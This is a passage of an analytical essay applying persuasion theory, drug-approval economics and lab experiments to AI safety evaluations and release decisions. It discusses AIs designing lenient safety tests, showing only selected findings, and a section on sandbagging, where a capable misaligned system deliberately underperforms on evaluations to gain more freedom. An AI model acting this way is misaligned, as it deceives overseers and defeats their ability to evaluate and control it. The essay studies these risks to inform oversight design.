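| Nothing | 60% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| The result of the test that is best for A's AI | 60% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| The truth | 100% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

B's AI alone would keep quiet, and the doctor would prescribe B to everyone. A's AI alone would design a test that got her to prescribe A to 80% of patients. Neither outcome lasts when both AIs are present, because one of them would gain by telling her the truth. A's AI would do so if she knew nothing, and B's AI would if she were relying on the test from A's AI. The two AIs' payoffs add up to 4 when she always prescribes correctly and to less otherwise, so whenever she makes mistakes, at least one AI is getting less than it would by revealing everything.

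The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to what a perfectly aligned AI would do, so a weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. Since that average tracks the human's payoff, she is already doing about as well as she would with an aligned AI. Collina and colleagues show that, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium. This result assumes that an aligned AI could tell her which action is best. They prove a similar result without that assumption for a human who first evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

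For a release decision, ε has to be very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the running example gives 0 for releasing an unsafe model, 0.9 for holding a model back and 1 for releasing a safe one. With no test, the human holds every model back and gets 0.9, while with full knowledge she gets 0.96 on average. A guarantee of 0.96 − 2ε therefore beats having no test only if ε is below 0.03. The margin is small because releasing an unsafe model is much worse than holding back a safe one, so holding everything back is already close to the best she can do.

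The condition is not necessary either. The two opposed AIs in the last subsection revealed everything, even though their payoffs don't depend on safety and so no average of them could match the human's payoff. The condition is useful for AIs that each care somewhat about the right outcome and are biased in different directions.

### Why nobody can simply compute the outcome

These results describe equilibria, in which every AI has already found its best policy given what the others do. Finding that policy can be hard. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies senders who choose their policies at the same time and send their signals independently. It shows that even with two senders, finding one sender's best policy against the other's, or even approximating it, is NP-hard when there are many states and actions. Computer scientists know no fast general method for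 NP-hard problems and doubt that one exists. The problem is hard because each signal from the other sender would leave the receiver with a different belief, and a sender must design one policy that works across all of those beliefs.

Finding an equilibrium is hard in a related sense, called PPAD-hardness, even with two senders, two states and four actions. That result applies when the receiver has more than one best action in some states, and when the senders have many possible signals. If she always has a unique best action, and the senders have enough signals between them, it is easy to find one equilibrium, in which they reveal the best action in every state and no single sender can undo this. But Hossain and colleagues prove that other equilibria may exist.

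They also trained neural networks to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change of policy. Across 1,250 randomly generated problems with two or four senders, the solutions the networks found were typically better for the senders than full revelation. This is consistent with the theorem of Collina and colleagues, which does not cover local equilibria and whose condition need not hold for random payoffs. But most training improves AI systems in small steps, so they might well settle at a local equilibrium where competition has not made them reveal everything the human needs to know.

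Simulations by Collina and colleagues are more encouraging, although the problems were small, with three to five states and up to six AIs. They found that adding a second AI significantly improved the worst equilibrium for the human in most cases. They describe their analysis as highly stylised, and note that it assumes a human who uses every AI optimally and draws the right conclusions from what she learns.

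### Do copies of one model count?

The cheapest way for a laboratory to get several AIs is to run one model several times. But copies with the same goal do not compete, however many there are. If every copy gains from any release, every weighted average of their payoffs also rises with any release, and in the running example no copy has a reason to improve on the one-in-six test. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, because no copy could undo what the others had revealed. But all the copies would prefer the equilibrium with the one-in-six test, and copies that reason alike may find it easy to reach.

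Copies might still differ by accident. In an appendix, Collina and colleagues consider AIs whose developers all aim at the human's payoff but miss it by random errors. If the errors are independent, they average out, and a formula gives a sufficient number of AIs. For two actions and two states, the formula gives about 2,820 AIs to bring ε down to 0.03 with 95% probability, though fewer may be enough in practice. But copies' errors are not independent. If training gave every copy the same bias of 0.1 towards release, averaging over any number of them would not reduce it, and that bias is more than three times what the release example can tolerate.

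Collina and colleagues also tested this by giving one language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 different wordings of the same instruction and having each of the resulting "AIs" score 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single version. But the "human" in that experiment was the same model with the original wording, so a bias common to all its versions could not show up. In a second experiment, the versions rated films, and the target was the average rating given by real people. The best combinations reduced the error by 71% to 75%, so rewording alone produced some useful variety. A simple average did worse than the best single version, and the researchers needed the human ratings to find the right weights, whereas the equilibrium theorem only requires that such weights exist. Both experiments measure the scores a model gives on request,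 which may not reflect what it would favour when designing a test. Copies may also propose similar tests, as Anthropic's parallel AI researchers tended to converge on similar ideas (discussed in a later section).

A laboratory can make copies compete by changing what it rewards. In the model of Collina and colleagues, an AI cares about what the human does, even if she chose another AI's advice, so two copies that both want releases have no reason to outdo each other. The laboratory could instead have each copy propose a test and reward only the copy whose test it uses. If one copy then offers a test with a false-pass rate of one in six, the other gains by offering one in seven, and the rate falls until one of them offers a fully revealing test, if one exists. This works only if the copies pursue the reward and the human can tell which test is better. In the earlier example of a test that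 looked for five flaws out of six, a rival that knew about the sixth would gain by pointing it out, but a copy that was also unaware of it could not.

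## Drug trials and the rule for approval

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug designs and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug. The company has the AI's role in the running example, and the FDA has the human's. But the FDA makes known what evidence it will accept before the company starts. According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), it usually wants two trials with a p-value below 0.05, or one large trial with a lower value, such as 0.005. (The p-value is the chance that a useless drug would have done at least as well in the trial.)

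So far, the human in the running example has waited for the result and then chosen what was best for her at that point. She can do much better by announcing a rule first and keeping to it.

### A standard set in advance

With a prior of 60% and a release threshold of 90%, the human gets an expected payoff of 0 from the AI's best test. Suppose she instead commits, before the AI proposes anything, to releasing only models that are at least 99% likely to be safe.

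The AI now does best with a test that every safe model passes, where a pass raises her belief that the model is safe to exactly 99%. A fail still lowers that belief to 0%, so by Bayes plausibility the chance of release must be 0.6/0.99, or 60.6%. Each release is worth 10 × 0.99 − 9 = 0.9 to her on average, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.606, or about 0.55.

| Standard she commits to | False-pass rate of the AI's best test | Chance of release | Human's expected payoff |
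|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 95% | 7.9% | 63.2% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 1.5% | 60.6% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.60 |

Moving from 90% to 99% prevents about six releases in every 100 models. All six are of unsafe models, and each would have cost her 9. The AI loses less than a tenth of its releases, so it still has every reason to propose a test. Her strictness helps only because it goes beyond what her own payoffs call for. (A human whose payoffs themselves put her threshold at 99% still ends up with 0.)

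The 99% rule can also leave her worse off than a 95% rule. Suppose even the best possible test passes 7.9% of unsafe models, so that a pass never raises her confidence that a model is safe above 95%. Under the 99% rule she releases nothing, not even the 60 safe models in every 100, and both sides get a payoff of 0. Under a 95% rule she would get 0.32. If she does not know how good the tests can be, she should choose 99% over 95% only if she thinks there is at least a 58% chance that some test can meet the 99% rule. She cannot rely on the AI to tell her, because an AI that could write a better test gets more releases if she believes that none exists.

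### Why she may not keep her word

Suppose she has announced the 99% rule and the AI returns a result that makes the model 95% likely to be safe. Releasing it is now worth 0.5 to her on average, and holding it back is worth nothing. The rule was meant to influence the AI's choice of test, and that choice has been made, so keeping to the rule now only loses her a good release. But if the AI expects her to give way at 95%, it can expect the same just above 90%. It will then propose its original test, and her payoff will fall back to about 0.

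A human who reviews many models has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to keep to her approval rule, and a law can take the choice away from her. She could also hand the decision to someone stricter. A reviewer who would lose 99 from an unsafe release will refuse a model that is 95% likely to be safe, even without a prior promise. He breaks even on the test that the AI designs for him, but her milder payoffs give her the full 0.55 from the same test.

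She needs none of this if the AI can keep testing. At 95% she can withhold approval until she sees more evidence. A fully revealing follow-up test would be worth more to her than an immediate release, so her refusal is believable if she loses nothing by waiting. Whether this works depends on who pays for the extra evidence.

### Who controls the research and who can commit

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this question with drug approval in mind. In their model, a company pays for research, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. Neither the company nor the regulator knows at the start whether the drug is good. Approval is worth the same to the company either way, while the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. Both prefer an early approval to a late one. The company can stop the research at any time, and it does so once the chance of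 approval no longer justifies the cost.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three divisions of power and match each to a period of American history. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to bring a drug to market, and doctors and patients could only choose whether to use it. A 1906 law punished false labelling. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress passed a 1938 law requiring safety data before sale, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. The thalidomide disaster led to amendments in 1962, after which the FDA could commit to a standard before research began.

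If research is free and delay is harmless, the regulator gains nothing from research that the company controls, as in Brocas and Carrillo's model. If the regulator can ask for more evidence, or commits to an approval standard, it learns everything the research can reveal.

This changes when research is expensive. The table shows their model applied to the running example, with the AI's developer as the company. The developer loses nothing from delay, but in both cases where it does any research, it spends on average about a quarter of the value of a release before it wins approval or gives up.

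| Arrangement | Belief needed for release | Developer gives up at | Chance of release | Developer's payoff after costs | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes one request, when it likes | 90% | 27% | 52% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Human can always ask for more | – | The start | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Human commits to her best standard | 97% | 41% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

A human who can always ask for more evidence, and loses nothing by waiting, will keep asking until she is certain. The developer foresees this and never starts experimenting. If waiting were harmful to her, she would stop asking at some point, but Henry and Ottaviani show that she would still demand more evidence than is good for her, because she does not pay for the research. Both sides gain if she can commit in advance to approving on less evidence, and the developer then keeps experimenting for longer after bad results.

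The 99% standard worked well when tests were free, but it is now a poor choice. The developer would stop testing as soon as the human's belief fell from 60% to 57%, so the human would release only 8% of models and her payoff would be 0.07. At 99.5%, the developer would do no research. Even under the human's best standard, only 33 of the 60 safe models in every 100 are released.

The regulator now has to promise to release a model she would rather see tested further, whereas with a single free test she had to promise to refuse a model she would want to release. Henry and Ottaviani find that the best standard rises with the regulator's initial confidence, so a regulator who could choose again after good results would raise it. They also report a result by McClellan (2017) on rules that respond to the course of the research. The best such rule starts with a fixed standard and lowers it when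 results are bad, to keep the company from giving up, but never below the point where approval is worthwhile.

Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the sum of the two sides' payoffs. Commitment scores higher in the table, at 0.31 against 0.26. If research cost twice as much, her best standard would be about 93%, and leaving the decision to apply with the developer would score slightly higher. They prove that this reversal always happens once research is expensive enough. But the sum counts a company's profit as a benefit to society. If the party that wants the release is an AI whose payoff is a score from training, there is little reason to count it. The human's own payoff never rises when she gives up control.

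Henry and Ottaviani's results assume a regulator who ignores the company's research costs. When high prices already give companies ample reason to test drugs, a regulator who counts those costs may want to commit to a stricter standard than usual, to discourage trials of unpromising drugs. Trial patients are also scarce, and Henry and Ottaviani cite a 2017 newspaper report of 1,000 immunotherapy trials competing for them.

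### When the trial's cost keeps bad drugs away

A company often knows more about its drug than the regulator does. The cost of a trial can then screen out useless drugs before anyone tests them. Aleksey Tetenov (2016) worked out how a regulator should set a test's error rate when it takes the sponsor's payoffs into account. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give a simple example. A trial costs $10 million, and it leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. A company that knows its drug is useless will apply if

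error rate × profit from approval > cost of the trial

If approval is worth $100 million, a 5% chance of it is worth $5 million, and a company with a useless drug doesn't apply. Every approved drug therefore works, despite the test's 5% error rate. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same chance is worth $50 million, and the company applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would deter these companies again.

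A trial that is excellent evidence for a minor drug can thus be poor evidence for a blockbuster. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* assumes that the final stage of trials costs $50 million. At an error rate of 0.005, that cost would deter a company from testing a useless drug only if approval were worth less than $10 billion. The calculation assumes that a useless drug, once approved, earns as much as a good one.

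In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company choose the size of its trial and pay for each participant. A company with a useless drug then runs the smallest trial allowed, since more data would only make approval less likely. They show that there is a critical error rate below which only companies with effective drugs apply. A regulator has no reason to set a lower rate, because that would keep out some effective drugs and no additional useless ones. Using public cost and revenue figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, they find that the customary rate of 0.05 is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical rate is between 0.1 and 0.2.

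Hossain and colleagues expect few useless drugs to become blockbusters, because doctors and later monitoring would expose them. This argument is less reassuring for AI, since an unsafe model may sell as well as a safe one until something goes wrong.

A regulator can also limit how much a company profits from approval. Bates and colleagues propose a menu of licences, each of which caps the company's profit according to the evidence. If a trial costs $10 million, a licence that requires passing at a 5% error rate could allow up to $200 million in profit, and one that requires passing at 0.5% could allow up to $2 billion. A company with a useless drug would at best break even on average with either licence. In general, the licence's average value to such a company must not exceed the trial's cost. The licence's value divided by that cost is what statisticians call an *e-value*, a measure of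 evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to companies that choose when to stop testing, as the AI did with its series of ablations. In one version, the company earns a payment each time its accumulated evidence first reaches a new level. For a useless product, the chance of the evidence ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, and the chance of it ever reaching 100 is at most one in a hundred. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could therefore let the company earn $50 million at 10 and a further $500 million at 100. A useless product would earn at most $5 million on average from each payment, or $10 million in total, so no stopping rule could make applying profitable on average. A staged release of an AI model could work the same way, with more users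 getting access as the evidence grows.

### Tests that cost almost nothing

All of these schemes require the applicant to have something to lose. Chugg and colleagues' scheme charges nothing for additional rounds but still relies on the entry cost. Many AI evaluations cost very little compared with the value of the decisions that depend on them. If a test costs $1,000 and a release is worth $100 million, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will apply unless the false-pass rate is below one in 100,000. An AI that proposes its own test may not face even that cost, because the laboratory pays for the computing.

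When the AI gives up nothing to run a test, it submits bad models as readily as good ones. The human can then learn from a pass only what Bayes' rule implies, which returns her to her original problem. Tests that use few resources make it easier to demand more evidence, so she should not make them use more just to discourage submissions. She can get the same deterrent effect without using up resources, for example by reducing the AI's reward each time a model fails.

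Suppose the laboratory fixes the test that one in six unsafe models passes. A release is worth 1 to the AI, and a failed test lowers its payoff by F. An AI that knows its model is unsafe expects 1/6 − (5/6)F from applying, so it doesn't apply if F is above 0.2. An AI with a safe model never fails this test, so it is never penalized. With F above 0.2, the AI therefore submits only safe models, and the human gets 0.6 from a test that was previously worth 0 to her.

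The penalty can screen out unsafe models only if the AI already knows which ones they are. If the AI is as uncertain as the human, it expects to pass two times in three and will apply unless F is above 2. With a penalty that high, it would propose nothing, and the safe models would go unused. A system trained to avoid failed tests might also learn to propose easier tests if the laboratory let it choose.

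### Requirements that a provider can get around

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a regulator who can observe only a model's behaviour. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that caps its price according to the test results. The aim is for every provider that meets the requirement to enter the market and every other provider to stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the patterns of results that count as failing form a closed, convex set, so any random mixture of failing patterns must also fail.

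Suppose a regulator requires more than 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for group A and 60% for group B, and another scores 60% and 90%. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator treats such mixtures as failures, it also rejects an honest provider whose single model scores 75% for both groups, because the results look the same.

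The same problem can arise whenever a regulator has several requirements. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulator may be able to enforce each item on a checklist separately but not all of them together, since a provider that fails any item fails overall. A safety review that covers refusals, honesty and behaviour when unobserved is such a checklist. Their result is about perfect enforcement through incentives. A regulator can still accept some errors, and reasons outside the theory may make a provider hesitate to rely on a mixture of bad models.

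### Evaluations that a capable system can fail on purpose

An AI may also influence a decision by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from September, examines when evaluations can protect people from a misaligned system that may sandbag. The system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

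In their example, people use a capability evaluation to decide how much freedom to give the AI. Suppose the right amount for an AI agent to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend more, and its bias is how much more. People want spending to be as close as possible to the right amount, and large errors are disproportionately bad. Their best spending limit would be $90 if they knew the bias was $10, and $70 if they knew it was $30.

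Whether evaluations help depends on how bias changes with capability. If more capable agents are less biased, they should get the higher limit of $90. Capable agents then have no reason to hide their abilities, and weaker, more biased agents cannot pass the test for that limit. In this case, people do as well by testing only for capability as they would by observing each agent's bias directly.

If more capable agents are more biased, people would like to give them the lower limit, but a capable agent can deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit meant for a weaker one. The best policy is then to set the same limit for every agent, about $78 if the two kinds are equally common, so the evaluation doesn't help. If bias rises and then falls with capability, the best policy sets a common limit for agents in part of the middle range and a higher one for the most capable agents.

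The result assumes that people know how bias and capability are related, which nobody knows for current systems. It also assumes that the agent can always underperform without detection. Bergemann and colleagues note that researchers have tried to bring out hidden abilities, such as by adding a little noise to a model, and a reliable method would prevent some of this underperformance. An AI does not need a plan to underperform in this way. If training removes the misconduct that people detect, the remaining systems may be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

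Their argument applies directly to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which they quote. All three policies make deployment depend on evaluation results and require stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. If those safeguards restrict something the model's training led it to pursue, the policy gives the model an incentive to score low on the evaluations.

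### Who may choose the tests

Under these policies, the company writes the rule, runs or commissions the tests and judges the result. In Google DeepMind's framework, for example, a "corporate governance body" decides whether the safety case is adequate. A company can also rewrite its rule, so it has the same difficulty as the human facing a 95% result. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

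The European Union's AI Act gives an outsider more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough. It can appoint independent experts, request access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission can therefore choose a test that the developer would not have proposed. But developers still carry out the routine evaluations themselves, and they do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, whereas drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell a drug.

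Other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to doing so and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court.

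An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own protocol would find nothing wrong with a test that passes one in six unsafe models. Outsiders can do more if they choose some of the tests and run them last, as with the laboratory's required ablation. An embedded evaluator would need the right to run such a final test regardless of what the company's own tests found, and the company would have to wait for the result before releasing the model.

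## People and language models playing the persuasion game

The results so far assume that the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and allows for the sender's motives, and that the sender finds the design that serves it best. Economists have tested both assumptions on students playing for money, and computer scientists have begun to give language models a related task.

### The courtroom example in a laboratory

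In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) turned the prosecutor's problem into a game with coloured balls. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A receiver with no information should guess blue, but one who thinks red is at least 50% likely can guess red.

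Before learning the colour, the sender used sliders to set how often each colour would produce the message "red", "blue" or a blank. The receiver saw these settings and then the message. In theory, the sender does best by sending "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. After a "red" message, the ball is then exactly 50% likely to be red, and the receiver guesses red two-thirds of the time overall.

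The experiment varied how firmly the sender was committed. In some sessions the original settings always applied. In others the sender could secretly change the settings after learning the colour, and the original ones then applied only 80% or 20% of the time. The experiment also varied whether senders could lie. In half of the sessions they could not send "red" for a blue ball or "blue" for a red one, so they could conceal the colour only by sending a blank message. The 384 New York University undergraduates who took part each kept one role for 25 rounds and changed partners between rounds. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

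Fréchette and colleagues measured how much senders revealed by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless to such a reader and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| | Original settings apply 20% of the time | 80% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
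| Sender can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only hide, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only hide, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could only hide information. Senders who can lie need commitment to be believed. When senders can only hide information and have made no commitment, a blank message suggests a blue ball. A sender who commits to sending blanks for some red balls too can use them to hide some blue ones. The changes were only 68% of the predicted size when senders could lie and 26% when they could only hide information.

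In theory, a ban on lying should make no difference under full commitment, but the last column shows that senders revealed far more with the ban (0.77) than without it (0.34). Preventing a sender from forging results may therefore matter more in practice than the theory implies.

### Senders who did not use their commitment

On average, senders understood what commitment was for. In the 80% sessions where they could lie, the correlation was 0.43 for their original settings and 0.02 for the settings they switched to after seeing the ball. When they could only hide information, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

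Individual senders differed widely around these averages. In the 2019 version of the paper, Fréchette and colleagues sorted the strategies from the 80% sessions with lying into four groups. About half, 46%, were close to the theoretical optimum. Another 30% sent "red" for every ball from the outset, so the messages carried no information and a Bayesian receiver would always have guessed blue. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*, because these senders behaved as though nothing bound them. Another 9% were consistent with a mild aversion to lying, and the remaining 15% had no clear pattern.

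When senders could hide the colour but not lie about it, 33% of strategies were commitment-blind. A sender without commitment has to reveal the colour under that rule, so the mistake that produced too little information when lying was allowed produced too much here. Aversion to lying cannot explain both departures, because it would have made messages more informative than predicted when lying was allowed.

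The prosecutor's design is therefore not obvious to everyone, even after 15 rounds of practice. People may do better when the task is easier. Fréchette and colleagues report that Nguyen (2017) let senders pick from a small set of ready-made strategies, and that a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. An AI that gets feedback on thousands of proposed tests could find the design by trial and error.

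In a supplement to the paper, Fréchette and colleagues describe sessions with 72 more students in which the receiver was harder to persuade because a correct guess of red earned her only 67 cents. She should guess red only if it is at least 75% likely, so the sender does best by choosing settings that send "red" for one blue ball in six instead of one in two.

Senders did reveal more: the gap between a Bayesian's average belief that the ball was red when it was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The theory predicted a rise about three times as large, from 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders kept using settings that would have persuaded a receiver with a 50% threshold but not this stricter one. A stricter release threshold should likewise lead to better tests, but a sender that adapts poorly may keep proposing tests that fail to persuade.

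### Receivers with different thresholds

Receivers responded to how committed the sender was. When senders could lie and the original settings always applied, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often if those settings made red more than 50% likely than if they did not. When the settings applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points. The students evidently understood that a sender who could change the settings had probably done so.

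They used the probabilities much less accurately. The supplement reports on 70 students who played a simplified version with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the correct posterior for red was above 50%, and 11% of the time when it was below. A Bayesian would always guess red in the first case and never in the second. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When the posterior was above 50%, they guessed red 62% of the time after the message "red" and 38% after "blue". If reviewers of AI systems react the same way, a result labelled "pass" will persuade them more than its error rates justify.

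Nearly nine in ten of these receivers made more than 80% of their guesses as if they had a fixed personal threshold. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some of the others demanded too much evidence and some too little. In the main sessions closest to cheap talk, where senders could lie and were rarely bound, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was too easily convinced.

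Because of such mistakes, receivers learned less from the messages than they could have. With full commitment and lying allowed, the correlation between the colour and their guesses was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a Bayesian reading the same messages.

But variation among receivers also gives the sender a reason to be more informative. The best settings against the students' actual behaviour had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50, which means the sender would send "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half.

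In the running example, suppose some reviewers release a model at 90% confidence and others insist on 95%, and the AI does not know who will read its report. A test aimed at 90% passes 66.7% of models, but only the lenient reviewers release them. A test aimed at 95% passes 63.2%, and everyone releases them. The AI does better with the stricter test if more than about 5% of reviewers are strict. If instead some credulous reviewers release at 75% and the rest at 90%, the AI does better with a test aimed at 75% than with one aimed at 90% only if more than five in six reviewers are credulous. A few sceptics can therefore protect everyone else, unless the AI finds out who the reader will be and designs the test for that person.

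### A reader with a systematic error

Evidence that people are not Bayesian does not by itself refute the theory. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that concavification still works for a large class of updating rules, in which the receiver's belief may be wrong but depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. The sender can redraw the graph with the correct posterior on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the sender's payoff from the action the receiver would take given her actual belief. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, so the rest of the method is unchanged. The class excludes receivers whose beliefs also depend on how a result is worded, such as a reader swayed by the word "red" itself.

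A simple example is a reader who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. If the human in the running example moves 80% of the way, a correct posterior of 90% takes her only from 60% to 84%. She reaches her 90% threshold when the correct posterior is 97.5%, so the AI has to write a test that can produce that posterior. If she overreacts and moves 20% too far, a correct posterior of 85% is enough.

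| Distance she moves towards the correct posterior | Correct posterior at which she releases | False-pass rate of the AI's best test | Chance of release | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never | – | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 97.5% | 3.8% | 61.5% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 90% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 120% | 85% | 26.5% | 70.6% | −0.35 |

Underreaction by the receiver has the same effect as the strict approval rule in drug trials, and she won't break her word because she sincerely believes the evidence is weaker than it is. Underreaction becomes a handicap below 75%, where even proof of safety would not persuade her. Overreaction removes the guarantee that a rational receiver never loses from persuasion, and she would have done better to ignore the test.

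*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that De Clippel and Zhang assume the sender has only one experiment. When the reader is Bayesian, a sender who can choose any experiment gains nothing by splitting it into steps. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das show that splitting the experiment often does benefit the sender when the reader underreacts to evidence.

Suppose the reader who moves 80% of the way sees two tests and treats her belief after the first as her prior for the second. Safe models pass both. The first test passes 26% of unsafe models, and a pass raises her belief that the model is safe to 80%, instead of the correct 85%. The second passes 32% of the remaining unsafe models and raises her belief to 90%. The two tests pass 8.6% of unsafe models, more than twice the 3.8% that a single test could pass and still bring her to 90%, and her payoff falls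 from 0.46 to 0.29. She gives two moderate results more credit than one strong result that is better evidence. A laboratory with cautious reviewers has a reason to show them all the evidence together.

### A reader who ignores how the evidence was chosen

A different error is to read each result correctly but forget that someone selected it. Reviewers are likely to rely on selected results, because a complete log may contain far more than anyone can read and an AI may choose which parts to show them.

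*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case but shows a person only a few of them. A *sophisticated* reader knows how the algorithm chooses which features to show. A *naive* reader uses the features shown and fills in the others from general experience, as if the algorithm's choice did not depend on the facts of the case.

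Suppose a model has three components, each with an independent 80% chance of being free of faults, and is safe only if all three are. The algorithm shows the reader its findings on two components, and both are clean. The naive reader concludes that the model is 80% likely to be safe, since only the third component is in doubt.

| How the algorithm chooses the two findings | Naive reader's belief after two clean findings | Correct belief |
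|---|---|---|
| At random | 80% | 80% |
| It includes a fault whenever there is one | 80% | 100% |
| It shows two clean findings whenever it can | 80% | 57% |

If she gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 3 from releasing an unsafe one, her threshold is 75%, and she releases the model in all three cases. Under the last rule, she releases about 90% of models and loses 0.64 on average. A sophisticated reader would refuse them all and lose nothing. Although every finding she sees is true, she makes the same mistake as a reader who treats the AI's best run out of ten as its only run.

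The naive reader can also fail to benefit from a helpful algorithm. With a threshold of 90%, she would refuse every model under the rule that reports faults first, even though two clean findings under that rule prove that a model is safe. Guo and Spiess assume throughout that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and they still find that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. If the rule is instead designed for naive readers, a sophisticated reader may learn far less than she could have.

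They recommend designing for the naive reader. The best rule for choosing which features to show her can feasibly be computed when the number of displayed features is fixed, whereas the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard to find. A good rule for naive readers highlights what is surprising about the case. Sometimes it also shows fewer features than it could, because a true but unrepresentative fact can lead her to guess the hidden ones wrongly.

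In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, a simple rule chose up to ten features to show separately for each home. It cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same features, and it even did better than showing all 43. These gains depend on the designer and the people making the estimates sharing a goal. Guo and Spiess note that a designer with other aims could mislead people just by choosing which features to show, mainly by not highlighting the most relevant ones.

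Experiments suggest that naive reading is common. Fréchette and colleagues cite Jin and others (2020), who found that receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent, and that senders disclosed less as a result. They also cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades that found less disclosure than the theory predicts.

### Language models as senders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to build a benchmark. They took claims on disputed topics from four collections of debates and arguments, including Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. One language model, the sender, wrote messages supporting a claim. Another, the receiver, rated the claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender's score was the rise in the receiver's rating after either one message or three rounds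 of exchange.

The main comparison covered seven senders on 475 claims, with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the receiver.

| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

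A single message had little effect, but over three rounds the stronger models moved the receiver by about a point. All the senders date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may well do better.

Cheng and You then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples, using the change in the receiver's view as the reward. Over three rounds, its average gain against the receiver used in training rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model without this training. With one message, it rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Some of the improvement carried over to receivers not used in training. Over three rounds, the better of two training methods raised the gain from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. Rewarding changes in the receiver's view was thus enough to make a small model more persuasive,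 without anyone having to give it an intention to persuade.

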